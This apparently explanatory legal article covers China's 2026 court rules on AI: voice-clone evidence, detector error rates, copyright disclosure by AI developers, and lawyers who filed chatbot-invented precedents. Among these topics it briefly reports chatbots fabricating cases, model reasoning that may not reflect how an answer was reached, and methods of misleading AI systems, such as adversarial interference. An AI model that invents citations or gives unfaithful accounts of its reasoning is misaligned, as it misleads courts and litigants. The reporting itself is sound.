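A blockchain is a shared record that is difficult to change later. Courts and evidence services usually use it to store a file's hash, a short code calculated from the file. If someone changes even one second of a recording, its new hash will not match the stored one.

Under Article 16 of the 2021 online litigation rules, if a technical check shows that the file matches its blockchain record, the court may find that nobody has altered it since it went on the chain. The other side can rebut this. If Mr Wu has reasonable grounds to challenge what happened after that point, Article 17 requires the court to consider four matters: whether the storage platform follows official rules, whether it has ties to a party and interfered with the process, whether its systems are secure and reliable, and whether its methods meet national or industry standards.

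But a recording may already have been fake when it was put on a blockchain. Under Article 18, if Mr Wu argues this and gives evidence or reasons, the court must examine the point. It may require Ms Lin to prove where the recording came from, how it was created and how she stored it. If she can't give proof or a reasonable explanation, and no other evidence supports the recording, the court won't accept it as authentic.

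The timing of the entry therefore matters a lot. An app that registers a call the moment it ends leaves almost no time for forgery. If Ms Lin registers the file six months later, on the day before she sues, the blockchain protects it only from that day on. Both entries pass the technical check, but the first is stronger evidence.

### What an AI label can and cannot prove

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese rules have required two kinds of label on AI content. One is a notice people can see or hear, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken announcement in an audio file. The other is hidden in the metadata and contains a statement that AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* presents the 2026 Opinions as a follow-up to these rules.

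A judge can quickly reject forged evidence if the forger leaves an AI label on it. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case* (2025), a claimant's representative in a rental dispute in Hubei submitted AI-generated photographs with the AI watermarks still visible. The judge noticed the watermarks, rejected the photographs and admonished the representative. The case doesn't show how a court would handle a forgery without a label.

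A missing label proves little. A forger may have used a foreign service or run an open model on a private computer. Copying, converting or re-recording a file can also remove its metadata without intent to deceive. The rules allow a provider to omit the visible or audible notice if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. A litigant who suspects that a particular service was used should ask the court to obtain that log early, because it may no longer exist by an appeal.

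Not all companies follow the labelling rules either. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said poor labelling was one of the targets of a campaign it had begun in April. The first stage dealt with more than 14,000 AI products for various violations. The regulator didn't say how many of these involved labelling, so the figure doesn't show how much AI content goes unlabelled. But a court would be unwise to assume that every Chinese service labels its AI content.

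A label that is present is better evidence than a missing one, but it may not show what the AI did, and it may be forged. If Ms Lin used an AI tool to remove traffic noise, the file may carry a label even though Mr Wu spoke every word. Mr Wu could also add a label to a copy of a genuine recording to discredit it, although the rules forbid forging labels as well as deleting them. The provider can often establish whether a label is real by checking the reference number against its records.

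### How a forensic appraisal works

If these checks leave a real dispute, the court can turn to a forensic appraisal. Recordings, photographs and video belong to a recognised branch of Chinese forensic work called audio-visual appraisal. The 2019 provisions set out the procedure:

1. The judge tells the parties that a fact needs an appraisal and sets a deadline for applying.
2. The party who applies pays the fee in advance.
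3. The parties try to agree on a qualified appraiser, and the court appoints one if they fail.
4. Both sides comment on the material before the appraiser uses it.
5. The appraiser signs a promise to work impartially and honestly, examines the material, and writes a report that explains the methods and the process.
6. The parties may object in writing, and the appraiser must respond. A party who still objects can have the appraiser called to the hearing if that party pays the attendance costs in advance.

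If the appraiser refuses to appear, the court can't rely on the report. A party can obtain a new appraisal only for serious reasons, such as an unqualified appraiser, a grave breach of procedure or a conclusion that clearly lacks support. Under the Ministry of Justice's general rules, an appraisal should take no more than 30 working days, and an extension normally adds at most another 30.

When a court requests an examination of a recording, it should ask separately whether a machine synthesised the speech. A traditional examination checks whether someone has cut or joined the file and whether the voice belongs to a particular person. The examiner looks at the format and metadata, listens for breaks in the background noise, studies the sound frequencies, and compares the file with test recordings from the same phone. A cloned voice might pass both checks, because a generator can produce the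 whole speech in one piece, so there may be no cuts to find, and the clone is designed to sound like the person.

It should also read the answer carefully. "No trace of editing found" means only that the examiner's methods did not detect any editing, and they might miss a better forgery. An opinion on the speaker's identity may be firm, tentative or inconclusive.

Forensic appraisers have begun to use AI themselves. Li, Cui and Yi (2026), in *Preliminary Study on the Application and Development of New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, describe this use as increasingly mature and widespread, and they tested what a representative model could do. Since the appraisal report must explain the appraiser's methods, the parties should be able to see whether an AI detector influenced the conclusion. They can then ask how often the detector is wrong on recordings like the one in dispute.

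An appraisal can be worth the trouble. In a sales dispute in the Beijing casebook, a local trading company and a Spanish group gave conflicting accounts, and an appraisal of their electronic contract resolved the impasse. But a short voice recording may give an examiner much less to analyze than a contract, which can contain a digital signature or a history of edits.

### How reliable detection is

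People can't reliably detect a cloned voice by ear. Xinhua's *法治护航* (2026) warns that a few photographs and tens of seconds of audio are enough to make a convincing digital double. In a 2025 study, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. When they heard a clone and the real person, they judged the two to be the same speaker about 80 percent of the time. A judge who knows Mr Wu's voice from the hearing could easily make the same mistake.

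Software does better, but not as well as laboratory scores suggest. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored much lower at separating fakes from genuine files than they had on earlier benchmarks, with drops of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Commercial programs did better, and the best one for audio was right about 89 percent of the time. None matched the estimated accuracy of human forensic analysts.

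Both studies are dated. Voice generators and detectors have improved since 2024, so error rates in late 2026 could be higher or lower. Social media clips also differ from a phone call in Mandarin or a regional dialect. A court should ask for test results on recordings similar to the one in dispute instead of relying on a general accuracy figure.

Even when a detector has a good accuracy figure, most of the recordings it flags may be genuine. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fake recordings and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine ones, and that 50 of every 1,000 recordings parties submit are fake. It would flag 45 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine recordings. Only 45 of the 140 flagged recordings, or 32 percent, would be fake.

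The general formula is

chance that a flagged file is fake = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, f is the share of genuine files that it wrongly flags, and p is the chance that the file was fake before anyone ran the test. With s at 90 percent, the results are:

| Chance of a fake before the test | 10 percent of genuine files flagged | 1 percent of genuine files flagged |
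|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 83 percent |
| 30 percent | 79 percent | 97 percent |
| 50 percent | 90 percent | 99 percent |

The same positive result can therefore be weak or strong, depending on the other evidence. If the phone, the call log and the file's history all support Ms Lin, the judge might start near the top row. If she has lost the phone and can't explain where the file came from, the judge might start nearer the bottom. Judges can't measure the starting figure exactly, but the table shows why they should examine the file's history before the detector's result.

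Running several detectors helps less than one might expect, because detectors trained on similar fakes may all make the same mistake. A recording may also be fake despite a negative result. If 30 percent of recordings were fake, this detector would pass 660 of every 1,000, and 30 of those would be fakes.

In another of the Beijing Internet Court's eight cases, a platform's software flagged a user's short post as containing unlabelled AI text. The platform hid the post and suspended the account for a day. The court held that the platform had to give a reasonable explanation for the result and had failed to do so. It also thought it unrealistic to expect the user to have kept drafts of something written on the spot. Although the case concerned a contract with a platform rather than a forged exhibit, its reasoning should still apply to a party who produces a detector's score and can't explain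 it.

### Ms Lin's recording, step by step

Suppose Ms Lin supports her bank record with a recording of a later phone call. On it, a man who sounds like Mr Wu says, "I know I still owe you the fifty thousand. Give me until June." Mr Wu denies saying this.

Ms Lin should stop using the recording app, leave the file where it is and bring the phone to court. If she has replaced the phone, the old one may still contain the original. A copy from a chat app is weaker evidence because the app may have compressed the sound and removed metadata. She should submit the whole call, since "I still owe you" might be the answer to a question about something else.

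According to the file's metadata, the phone created the file at 8:16 p.m. on 12 March. The phone company's record shows a call between the two numbers from 8:12 to 8:16. The match supports her account, though it can't show what they said. A creation date in May would need an explanation, which might be innocent, because copying a file can change its date.

The judge or a specialist checks for a spoken notice and a hidden label and finds neither. Their absence removes one possible objection but adds little to Ms Lin's case.

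If Mr Wu objects that the recording is fake, he will do better to give specific reasons. He might point out that dozens of his videos are online, that the voice uses a phrase he never uses, or that the recording lasts six minutes although the call lasted four. A judge should be wary of an objection without such reasons, because people can also use the existence of deepfakes to escape genuine evidence. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) calls this advantage the "liar's dividend" and proposes new jury instructions to prevent it.

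The American rules committee has considered a formal test for this stage, but it kept the draft in reserve when it published Rule 707. Under the draft, a person who alleges that AI faked an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. The Chinese rules set no such threshold for an ordinary recording, so the judge has more freedom to decide when an objection justifies an appraisal.

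If Mr Wu's reasons raise a real doubt, the judge should explain that the recording needs an appraisal and set a deadline. Ms Lin would normally have to apply, because she is using the recording to prove the loan. She should ask for all three examinations, covering editing, the speaker's identity and synthesis. The appraiser will need a sample of Mr Wu's voice. If he refuses without good reason, the judge may hold the refusal against him.

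Ms Lin pays the appraisal fee in advance. A fee of 8,000 yuan would be 16 percent of her claim, so she might reasonably ask whether she needs the recording at all. The court decides in its judgment who finally pays, and it is often the loser. But if she misses the deadline or doesn't pay, and the judge can't establish the fact without an appraisal, she bears the consequences of failing to prove it. This may change if the recording is presumed authentic, because Mr Wu would then need evidence to rebut the presumption and would have good reason to apply for the appraisal and pay for it himself.

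If the appraiser finds no editing or synthesis and thinks the speaker is Mr Wu, the judge will probably accept the recording, because the phone data and the call record support the same conclusion. If the appraiser finds that the speech is synthetic, the judge should reject it. Ms Lin could in theory still win on the bank record, although the judge would have little reason to trust her own account. Any punishment for forgery is a separate question, because a fake recording doesn't by itself show who made it or whether she knew it was fake.

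**An inconclusive result.** The appraiser may report that the recording is too short or too compressed for an opinion. The judge doesn't have to exclude it, but she can't base a finding on doubtful electronic data alone. Mr Wu doesn't have to prove that it is a fake. If he has no evidence that the transfer repaid an older debt, Ms Lin can win on her bank record. If he produces an old IOU with her signature, she needs further proof that this transfer was a new loan. If the doubtful recording is her only further proof, she will probably lose and may have to bear the 8,000 yuan as well.

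## Proving what happened inside an AI system

Ms Lin could bring her own phone to court. An illustrator who thinks an image generator has copied her drawing can save the image it produced, but the training data, training records and model are on the company's computers. Sun Haoliang warns in 法治日报 that claimants' rights would mean nothing in practice if courts insisted on the traditional approach to proof in such cases.

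The 2026 Opinions address this problem with a copyright rule in Article 12 and duties for judges in Article 17. Judges can use both alongside their older powers to make a party hand over evidence.

### The copyright rule in Article 12

Judge Li Jian of the SPC explained the rule at the September press conference, according to 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). A right holder who sues the developer or provider of an AI service must first give evidence of preliminary facts, including that the system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to her work. A developer that denies infringement must then give evidence about the sources of the training data, the training process and how the model runs. If necessary, it must also support its account with scientific theory. Li explained that the rule is needed because AI is complex and opaque, and outsiders can't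 obtain this evidence.

Substantial similarity concerns how an artist expresses an idea. Anyone may draw a fox with a lantern or imitate a watercolour style. The claimant must show that the generator's picture shares enough of her choices, such as the pose, the composition and unusual details.

In an ordinary copying case, the illustrator would also have to show that the defendant had seen her work or had a chance to see it. Li's open-ended list for the first step does not mention this requirement. Leaving it out makes sense because the equivalent for a model is training on the work, and usually only the developer knows whether that happened. If courts follow Li's description, the illustrator can make the developer respond without first proving that her drawing was in the training data.

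The developer might argue that the drawing was never in its data, that it had a licence to use the drawing, that a user uploaded the drawing and asked for a variation, or that the subject is so simple that similar pictures are bound to appear. Each argument needs different records. An upload log can help show that a user supplied the drawing, but it is irrelevant to whether the drawing was in the developer's data.

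These records also help a court divide responsibility. Under Article 12, judges consider how much control each party had, who supplied the training data, what each party did to produce the content, what precautions they took, and who profited. A user can also be liable for generating content substantially similar to an earlier work if they knew or should have known of that work and had no legal excuse such as fair use.

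### Does the burden of proof shift?

Commentators differ in how strictly they describe the developer's duty. 第一财经 reports that a court should order the developer to provide the material, while Zhao writes that a developer "may be required" to produce it. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom 第一财经 interviewed, considers this forced disclosure the most groundbreaking part of the copyright rules. But a duty to disclose doesn't settle who loses if the developer hands over everything it has and the judge still can't tell whether the model copied the drawing.

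A developer that says it did not copy the drawing is denying a fact on which the illustrator's claim depends. This differs from relying on a licence or statutory exception, which the Copyright Law requires the defendant to prove. The phrase "non-infringement defence" might suggest that the developer loses unless it proves that it did not copy, because a party who raises a defence often has to prove it.

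When a patent covers a process for making a new product, the Patent Law shifts the burden of proof by requiring another maker of the same product to prove that its process is different. The legislature has made no similar rule for AI and copyright, and a policy document such as the 2026 Opinions can't create one.

Article 12 is closer to the SPC's 2020 judicial interpretation on evidence in intellectual property cases. If a patented process makes a product that is not new, the patent owner must first show that the defendant's product is the same, that the defendant quite probably used the patented process, and that the owner made reasonable efforts to prove that use. The court may then require the defendant to show that its process is different. The interpretation also lets a court ask a party for evidence because that party holds it.

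Article 12 is therefore better read as shifting the duty to produce evidence while leaving the risk of losing with the right holder. The distinction matters only in close cases. A judge can infer copying even from incomplete records if the two pictures share 20 unusual details. But if they share only three, and the company's records are genuine but inconclusive, the illustrator loses. A court that thought the burden of proof had shifted would rule for the illustrator in the second case, so the SPC should settle the point in a reference case.

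### Making a company hand over its records

A claimant can ask the court to order the other side to produce a document, and the 2019 provisions on civil evidence extend the rules on documents to electronic data. She must apply in writing before the deadline for evidence, identify the document, explain what it would prove and why that matters, and give grounds for believing the other side has it. The court then hears the other side.

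A request for "all training data" would probably fail because it is too vague. The illustrator would do better to ask for the index of images that the company collected from her website, with the collection dates.

If the company refuses, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means that it treats the refusal as support for the other side's case. How far it may go depends on the rule:

- **General rule on refusal:** if a party refuses without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what the document contains.
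- **General rule on destruction:** if a party destroys the document to obstruct the case, the court may accept the fact that the document was meant to prove.
- **Intellectual property cases:** if a party refuses a lawful demand without good reason, submits false evidence or destroys evidence, the court may presume that the other side is right on the point the evidence concerns.

If the company withheld its image index, the court could therefore presume that the company had trained on the illustrator's drawing, but it would not have to. The illustrator would still have to show that the two pictures were similar, because the index has no bearing on that.

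A company can't hand over a log it never kept, and a missing log does not prove bad faith. But without one, the company has little to support its denial under Article 12. Developers therefore have good reason to record where their data came from before anyone sues.

Sun also mentions the courts' power to preserve evidence, which matters because a company may replace its model every few months. A court could order the company to keep the old version and related records until the case ends. The illustrator should explain why the evidence might disappear, and the court should choose a method that disrupts the company's business as little as possible.

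A developer may object that the index would reveal trade secrets by showing competitors how it built its model. Under the 2020 rules, the court must protect confidential evidence before anyone in the case sees it. It can require a confidentiality agreement or a written promise, or order people not to use the material outside the lawsuit. It can also limit access to certain people, and the parties discuss the material in a closed hearing. Given these protections, secrecy usually justifies restricting access but not refusing it altogether.

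Mathematicians have had a similar dispute with AI companies that announce new proofs but keep their models' reasoning secret. In 科技日报's *当AI批量产出科研成果* (2026), Wang Xiting of Renmin University proposes publishing the key steps and giving independent researchers controlled access to the rest. A court could likewise let the illustrator read the search results but allow only her expert to see the index.

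### The specialists a judge can call on under Article 17

Article 17 requires the judge to guide the parties' evidence and to use four kinds of helper on technical questions.

The guidance helps people without lawyers most. A judge might tell the illustrator that she has shown when the generator made its picture but not when she published hers. But the judge should not build her case for her, because the company is entitled to a neutral court.

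The four helpers have different roles under existing law:

| Helper | Who brings them in | What they do | How the judge uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay assessor | The court draws a name at random, if necessary from a list of people with relevant knowledge | Sits with the judges, asks questions and votes | The vote counts towards the decision |
| Forensic appraiser | The parties agree on one, or the court appoints one | Examines the material and writes an opinion | The opinion is evidence that both sides can challenge |
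| Expert assistant | A party applies to bring one or two | Questions the appraiser and explains technical points | The court treats the explanation as that party's own statement |
| Technical investigator | The court assigns one | Suggests what to investigate, helps with inspections and advises the judges | The advice is for reference, and the investigator has no vote |

The court treats the expert assistant's explanation as the party's own statement, so the explanation alone can't prove a disputed fact. The assistant is most useful for finding weaknesses, such as a search method that would miss resized copies of a drawing. The appraiser can measure how much two pictures have in common, but the judge has to decide whether that amounts to infringement.

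Under the SPC's 2019 rules on technical investigators, the parties do not see the investigator's written opinion, so they may never learn of a mistake in it about how the model works. They do have a right to know who the investigator is and to object to a conflict of interest. A careful judge would raise the main technical points at the hearing, so that both sides can respond before she relies on them.

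Article 17 probably doesn't require all four in every case. Lay assessors can't sit when a single judge hears a case, and an appraisal would make little sense if it cost more than the claim.

### How courts have handled proof so far

In *Li v. Liu*, a Beijing Internet Court case about a portrait made with Stable Diffusion, the claimant, Li, had to prove how he had made the picture. Liu had cropped out Li's watermark and put the picture in an online article. Li had chosen the model, written prompts for what to include and leave out, and set the parameters. According to the court's summary (2025), the judges accepted that Li had made the picture independently because there was no evidence to the contrary.

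The court's inspection was fairly easy to arrange because people can download Stable Diffusion and run it themselves. The inspection also concerned only the effect of Li's inputs, so nobody needed to know what the model had been trained on. A court that wanted to inspect a closed commercial generator would need the company's cooperation and would have to make sure it was testing the right version.

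In the cases about the cat pendant and the post flagged as AI text, the same court ruled against the side that had run the AI process and couldn't document or explain it. So even before Article 12, the court expected whoever controlled an AI process to provide evidence about it.

The Guangzhou Internet Court took a different approach in a case reported by 新民周刊 (2025), finding that an AI image platform had not taken reasonable care to prevent infringement. It ordered the platform to adopt technical measures against infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan for losses and reasonable expenses. A claimant may not need the training records to prove a lack of precautions, because she can often do so by testing the service, for example by showing that it draws a famous character whenever someone types the character's name.

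Courts have had only three months to apply Article 12, and no widely reported ruling yet shows how much detail they will demand from developers.

### An illustrator sues an image-generator company

Suppose that in March 2024 Ms Qiao, a freelance illustrator, posted a drawing of a one-eared fox carrying a paper lantern over a tiled roof. In October 2026 she finds a very similar picture in an online shop. The file's hidden AI label names the company behind an image generator.

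Ms Qiao submits her layered drawing files and the dated post to show that the work is hers. She saves the shop's picture with its label. She then enters the prompt "a fox carrying a lantern across a roof at night" into the generator 100 times. Twelve of the resulting pictures have the missing ear, the same pose and the same pattern of tiles.

She keeps all 100 pictures, along with the prompt, the settings and the model version. Sun explains that a judge assessing AI-generated content offered as evidence should consider how the prompt affected the result and whether repeated tests are consistent. If her prompt described the missing ear, the pictures would be weak evidence, because the likeness might come from her words. Submitting the 12 matches and hiding the other 88 would be worse, because the court might treat it as false litigation.

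The company denies copying. It submits a list of its data sources and a report of a search that found no file identical to Ms Qiao's drawing.

Ms Qiao's expert assistant points out that a search for identical files would miss a smaller or cropped copy. The assistant also asks whether the company trained its model from scratch or adapted another firm's, in which case the drawing might be in that firm's data. Following Article 17, the judge tells the company that its evidence doesn't yet cover either point.

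Ms Qiao asks for a production order covering a search for similar images and the records of the original model. The company objects that its data is a trade secret. The judge allows only Ms Qiao's lawyer and the expert assistant to see the results, after they sign a confidentiality agreement. If another firm holds the records of the original model, the court can ask that firm for them.

The judge decides to inspect the generator by running it herself, and the technical investigator advises her on how many pictures to make. If the generator produces a close match to the drawing 12 percent of the time, the chance of seeing none in n attempts is 0.88 to the power of n. With ten attempts, that is about 28 percent, so a judge relying on a short demonstration could easily clear a company that had copied the drawing. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

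The company could also run a different model from the one its customers use. A research prototype might eventually lead to a way to rule this out. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that lets a provider prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's internal values. In a test on a large language model, an ordinary processor checked the proof in about 17 seconds, but generating the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing time as producing the answer. For now, the court would have to compare version records and preserve a copy of the model.

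If the new search finds a resized copy of the drawing, Ms Qiao has strong evidence of copying. If it finds nothing, and the records show that the company stopped collecting data in January 2024, the company has a good defence, because she published the drawing two months later. The judge should then look for another explanation, such as a user having uploaded the drawing. If the company refuses to search, the judge may presume that it trained on the drawing.

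Proof of copying might be enough for a judge to order the company to stop producing the picture. Before awarding damages, the judge would also consider whether the company was at fault, including what it did to prevent copies.

### Whether small claimants can manage the first step

Article 12 arguably helps only people who get past the first step. Ms Qiao was lucky that the generator was open to the public and often copied her drawing. If it had produced the picture only once, for a user she couldn't identify, she might have had nothing to test. A design company's internal system would be harder still to test, because she couldn't use it.

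She should also record her tests before complaining to the company, because it may respond by blocking her prompt or changing the model. That would stop the copying but destroy the easiest proof. If she expects the model to change, she should ask the court to preserve evidence.

Money may be the larger obstacle. The Guangzhou award of 10,000 yuan covered expenses as well as losses. If a claimant spent 8,000 yuan on a notary, a lawyer and an expert, the same award would leave her 2,000. Ms Qiao can generate 100 pictures herself as a first step, which is cheaper than having the training data examined, but a rule on evidence can't make a small claim worth pursuing.

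Courts could help by accepting simple tests at this stage. A complete screen recording that shows a neutral prompt and every output should be enough to require the company to answer. Requiring the claimant to get an appraisal first would defeat the purpose of Article 12.

### When training records do not explain the picture

Developers also object that a company could hand over every record and still be unable to explain why its model drew a one-eared fox. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *生成式人工智能：知识产权导航* (2024) warns that it's generally impossible to determine whether, or how far, particular training data influenced an output.

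That is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation, but a court deciding a copyright claim can work with simpler facts: whether the drawing was in the training data, how many copies there were, and whether the model produces something close to it from a neutral prompt. If the first and third are true, coincidence is unlikely, even if nobody can trace the calculation from the drawing to the output. According to the drafters' commentary, as reported by 第一财经, some participants in the drafting debate said that generative AI may reproduce works from its training data in certain circumstances.

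The records can also make a picture look copied when it wasn't. A model may have trained on Ms Qiao's drawing and still have produced a picture that takes nothing from it. The fact that her drawing was in the training data should therefore carry little weight if the two pictures have only a fox and a roof in common.

The generator's own explanation of why it drew the fox would prove almost nothing, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer, as researchers told 科技日报.

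### Proving fault outside copyright

Article 12's rule on proof applies only to copyright. For most other harms, the claimant must prove fault under Article 3 unless a statute provides otherwise. The judge's duties under Article 17 and the general rules on production orders still apply.

Sometimes a claimant can prove fault without seeing inside the system. Under Article 7, a provider whose AI generates false and damaging statements about someone becomes liable if it receives proper notice and doesn't act promptly. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's identity. Sun adds that it needn't contain a web address, because the content may not exist anywhere until the model generates it. The victim can send the notice, repeat the question a week later and save the answer.

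Unfair pricing is harder to prove from the outside. 法治日报 reports that a business is liable if it uses an algorithm to set unreasonably different prices or other terms for the same product and causes harm. Suppose a travel app charges Ms Lin 680 yuan for a room and offers it to her friend for 520. She should record both screens at the same moment, showing the same dates and cancellation terms. The company may reply that her friend had a new-customer discount, and only its pricing records can show whether that is true.

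Ms Lin may not have to prove fault, however. The Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault when a company's handling of personal information infringes someone's rights and causes damage. If she can show that the app used her purchase history to set the price, the company would have to prove that it was not at fault. She can ask for a copy of her personal information before she sues, which may help her show that the app used it this way.

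The 2026 Opinions, as quoted in 人民网's *“说法”特别策划——为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026), refer courts to the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law for crashes involving driver assistance. An injured pedestrian can usually claim from the driver's side without explaining how the software works. The technical dispute begins when someone blames the carmaker. A carmaker can be liable for a defective product without being at fault, but the claimant still has to prove the defect and that it caused the injury.

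The car's data may show what the sensors detected, when the system warned the driver, and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. Even these records need checking, because some drivers fit devices that fool the monitoring system, and the log might then record a sleeping driver as attentive. Article 20 mentions fitting such devices as a possible basis for prosecution.

Missing records can also change how much each side pays. Shen Weixing told CCTV News (央视新闻) that the driver and the other responsible parties pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court can't separate their shares. Suppose a crash causes 400,000 yuan in losses and full records would show that the carmaker was 80 percent responsible. The carmaker would owe 320,000 yuan with those records, but only 200,000 if they were missing and the court split the loss equally between it and the driver. Before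 dividing the loss equally, a judge should find out why the records are missing and consider an adverse inference.

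## Checking and declaring AI-written court papers, and the penalties for false material

AI can also get the law wrong. A chatbot may describe Ms Lin's loan to Mr Wu accurately but support her claim with a precedent that does not exist. The judge would waste time searching for it, or might rely on it if nobody checked.

### What a filer must do

The procedural articles of the 2026 Opinions cover pleadings, case-research reports and similar papers that litigation participants generate with AI. According to 刘, Si Yanli of the SPC set out the duties at the September press conference:

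1. Before filing, carefully check that the laws, judicial interpretations and cases in the paper are real and accurate.
2. On filing, tell the court how AI helped.
3. Take legal responsibility for the content.

A litigation participant can be a party, a lawyer or other representative, a witness or an expert. So Mr Wu has the same duties as a lawyer if he writes his own defence with a chatbot.

Besides confirming that a case's number exists, Ms Lin's lawyer should open the judgment in an official database and compare the court, facts and reasoning with the chatbot's description. For a statute or interpretation, the lawyer should compare the wording with the official text and make sure it is still in force. Asking the same chatbot whether its case is real is not a check, because that answer may also be made up.

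Si ruled out both hallucination and "technological neutrality" as excuses. The neutrality argument is that a tool is neutral, so its user isn't to blame for what it produces.

人民法院报 notes that the declaration must be truthful, but neither the newspaper nor Si describes a standard form. Ms Lin's lawyer could name the tool, state that she used it to find cases and draft the legal argument, and give the date she checked each citation against the official text. The judge would then know which paragraphs to look at first.

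### How often models invent answers

Even a chatbot that rarely makes up citations is risky to use for a pleading that has many. Suppose it makes up one citation in 50, and the errors are independent. The chance that a pleading with ten citations contains at least one made-up citation is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

Spot checks don't help much. If one of ten citations is false and a lawyer checks two at random, she has an 80% chance of missing the false one. An AI tool that searches a real legal database should produce fewer made-up cases, but it can still describe a real case incorrectly.

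### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In 2025 the Tongzhou District People's Court in Beijing heard a dispute over shares that one person held on behalf of another. The claimant's lawyer, surnamed Yang, submitted fake AI-generated precedents without checking them. In its judgment, the court severely criticised Yang's conduct.

The sanction was financially mild, and 刘 mentions no fine. But anyone who reads the judgment, including the client who paid for the research, will see the criticism. The SPC has also put the case in the People's Court Case Database, so other courts can follow its approach. Si said that courts had found a number of invented cases by then and the news media had reported on the problem in January 2026.

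A case from the Xiling District People's Court in Yichang, Hubei, gives a fuller picture of what can go wrong. The lawsuit concerned a product that someone had passed off as medicine. According to 极目新闻's *案号是假的，案例是错的* (2026), the judge checked the lawyer's bundle of legal materials and found several kinds of error:

- A real case with a working web link, but with an invented summary of what the court had decided.
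- A case from another province with a number that did not appear on the official judgments website.
- A real case number that belonged to an unrelated criminal judgment about assisting online crime.
- A judicial interpretation with altered wording.
- A government notice with invented key provisions.

The lawyer said that an assistant had collected the materials with an AI tool and that nobody had fully checked them before filing. The court replied that a lawyer must review whatever she submits and that using AI was no excuse. The judge admonished the lawyer at the hearing.

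A search for case numbers would have caught only two of these errors. Someone had to read the judgment to find the invented summary and check the official text to find the altered interpretation. A law firm that lets assistants use AI should therefore keep a copy of each cited source for the responsible lawyer to read before signing.

### The Xiamen Maritime Court's stricter rules

The Xiamen Maritime Court dealt with disclosure a year before the SPC did. In a 2025 case about whether an arbitration agreement was valid, the court noted that the claimant's lawyer might have used AI to prepare a submission. The Blavatnik School of Government describes the ruling as reportedly the first of its kind in China. The court held that a person who uses AI must fully disclose it when it may materially affect the substance of a case, including the evidence and arguments. It ordered the lawyer to provide:

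- the names of the AI tools;
- the purpose and scope of their use, such as legal research or drafting;
- a record of exactly which evidence, arguments or other passages they had helped with;
- an assurance that the lawyer or another qualified person had made a final check;
- a commitment to follow the rules on data security, personal information and confidentiality.

The judges drew on a 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London. Arbitration guidelines don't bind Chinese courts, but China had no national rule on the question at the time.

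In September 2025 the court followed the ruling with trial guidelines for litigation participants. The guidelines allow litigants to use AI but forbid them to fabricate or alter evidence with it or to distort the facts. Litigants must check AI-assisted documents and take full responsibility for them. If they use AI in connection with evidence, important facts or anything else that could affect the result, they must identify the AI-generated passages and disclose the tool, its settings, the input data, the prompts and how they checked the output.

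The prompts are the most questionable item on that list. Suppose Mr Wu's lawyer types, "My client has lost the receipt for his repayment. What is his best argument?" If the lawyer must hand over the prompt, the court learns about a weakness that the client disclosed in confidence, and Ms Lin may too. When AI has produced or analysed evidence, prompts can show whether someone steered the result, but they are much less useful for legal argument, which the judge can test by reading the cited law.

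The 2026 Opinions require less detail than the Xiamen guidelines but apply to more ordinary drafting. According to Si, a litigant who uses AI to generate a pleading must declare it, even if the AI could not have affected the outcome. The Xiamen guidelines go further on evidence, which the national duty to declare may not cover. A lawyer who appears in Xiamen should follow both. Elsewhere the guidelines have no force, but they are a useful checklist for evidence produced with the help of AI.

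### From a reprimand to prison

Chinese law penalized false evidence and fabricated lawsuits long before chatbots existed. The 2026 Opinions refer judges to those existing penalties, which depend on what the person did. The most serious ones also depend on intent.

| Conduct | Main legal basis | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Filing unchecked citations | 2026 Opinions and the general duty of good faith | The court ignores the citations and criticises or admonishes the filer |
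| Forging important evidence and obstructing the case | Civil Procedure Law, Article 114 | Fine or detention |
| Inventing the basic facts of a lawsuit to harm others | Civil Procedure Law, Article 115 | Dismissal, with a fine or detention |
| Suing on invented facts, above the criminal threshold | Criminal Law, Article 307-1 | Up to three years in prison, or three to seven in serious cases |
| Helping a party forge evidence, in serious circumstances | Criminal Law, Article 307 | Up to three years in prison |

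Under Article 118 of the Civil Procedure Law, a court can fine an individual up to 100,000 yuan and an organisation between 50,000 and 1 million yuan. It can also detain a person for up to 15 days, with or without a fine. The president of the court must approve either measure. The person can ask the next higher court to reconsider the decision once, but the penalty takes effect in the meantime.

Article 114 applies to "other people" as well as litigation participants. If Ms Lin's cousin makes a false bank record for her with an image generator, the court can fine the cousin too.

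An invented precedent fits Article 114 less easily, because the article punishes forging important evidence and a precedent is an argument about the law, not evidence of what happened between Ms Lin and Mr Wu. A fine under this article would therefore be open to challenge, even though a lawyer who deliberately makes up a case has behaved much worse than Yang. The court could still criticise or admonish the lawyer and refer the matter to the lawyers' association or the local justice bureau. If Mr Wu's side had to pay for extra legal work, SPC guidance from 2016 also lets courts support a claim for reasonable lawyers' fees when the other side has clearly abused its procedural rights.

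**False litigation.** Si described how parties may interfere with an AI system or mislead it in order to invent the facts of a lawsuit. The 2026 Opinions name four methods:

- removing or altering the label that marks content as made by AI;
- giving a model targeted prompts to obtain a desired result;
- presenting only selected results;
- adversarial interference, which means deliberately disturbing a system so that it produces a wrong result.

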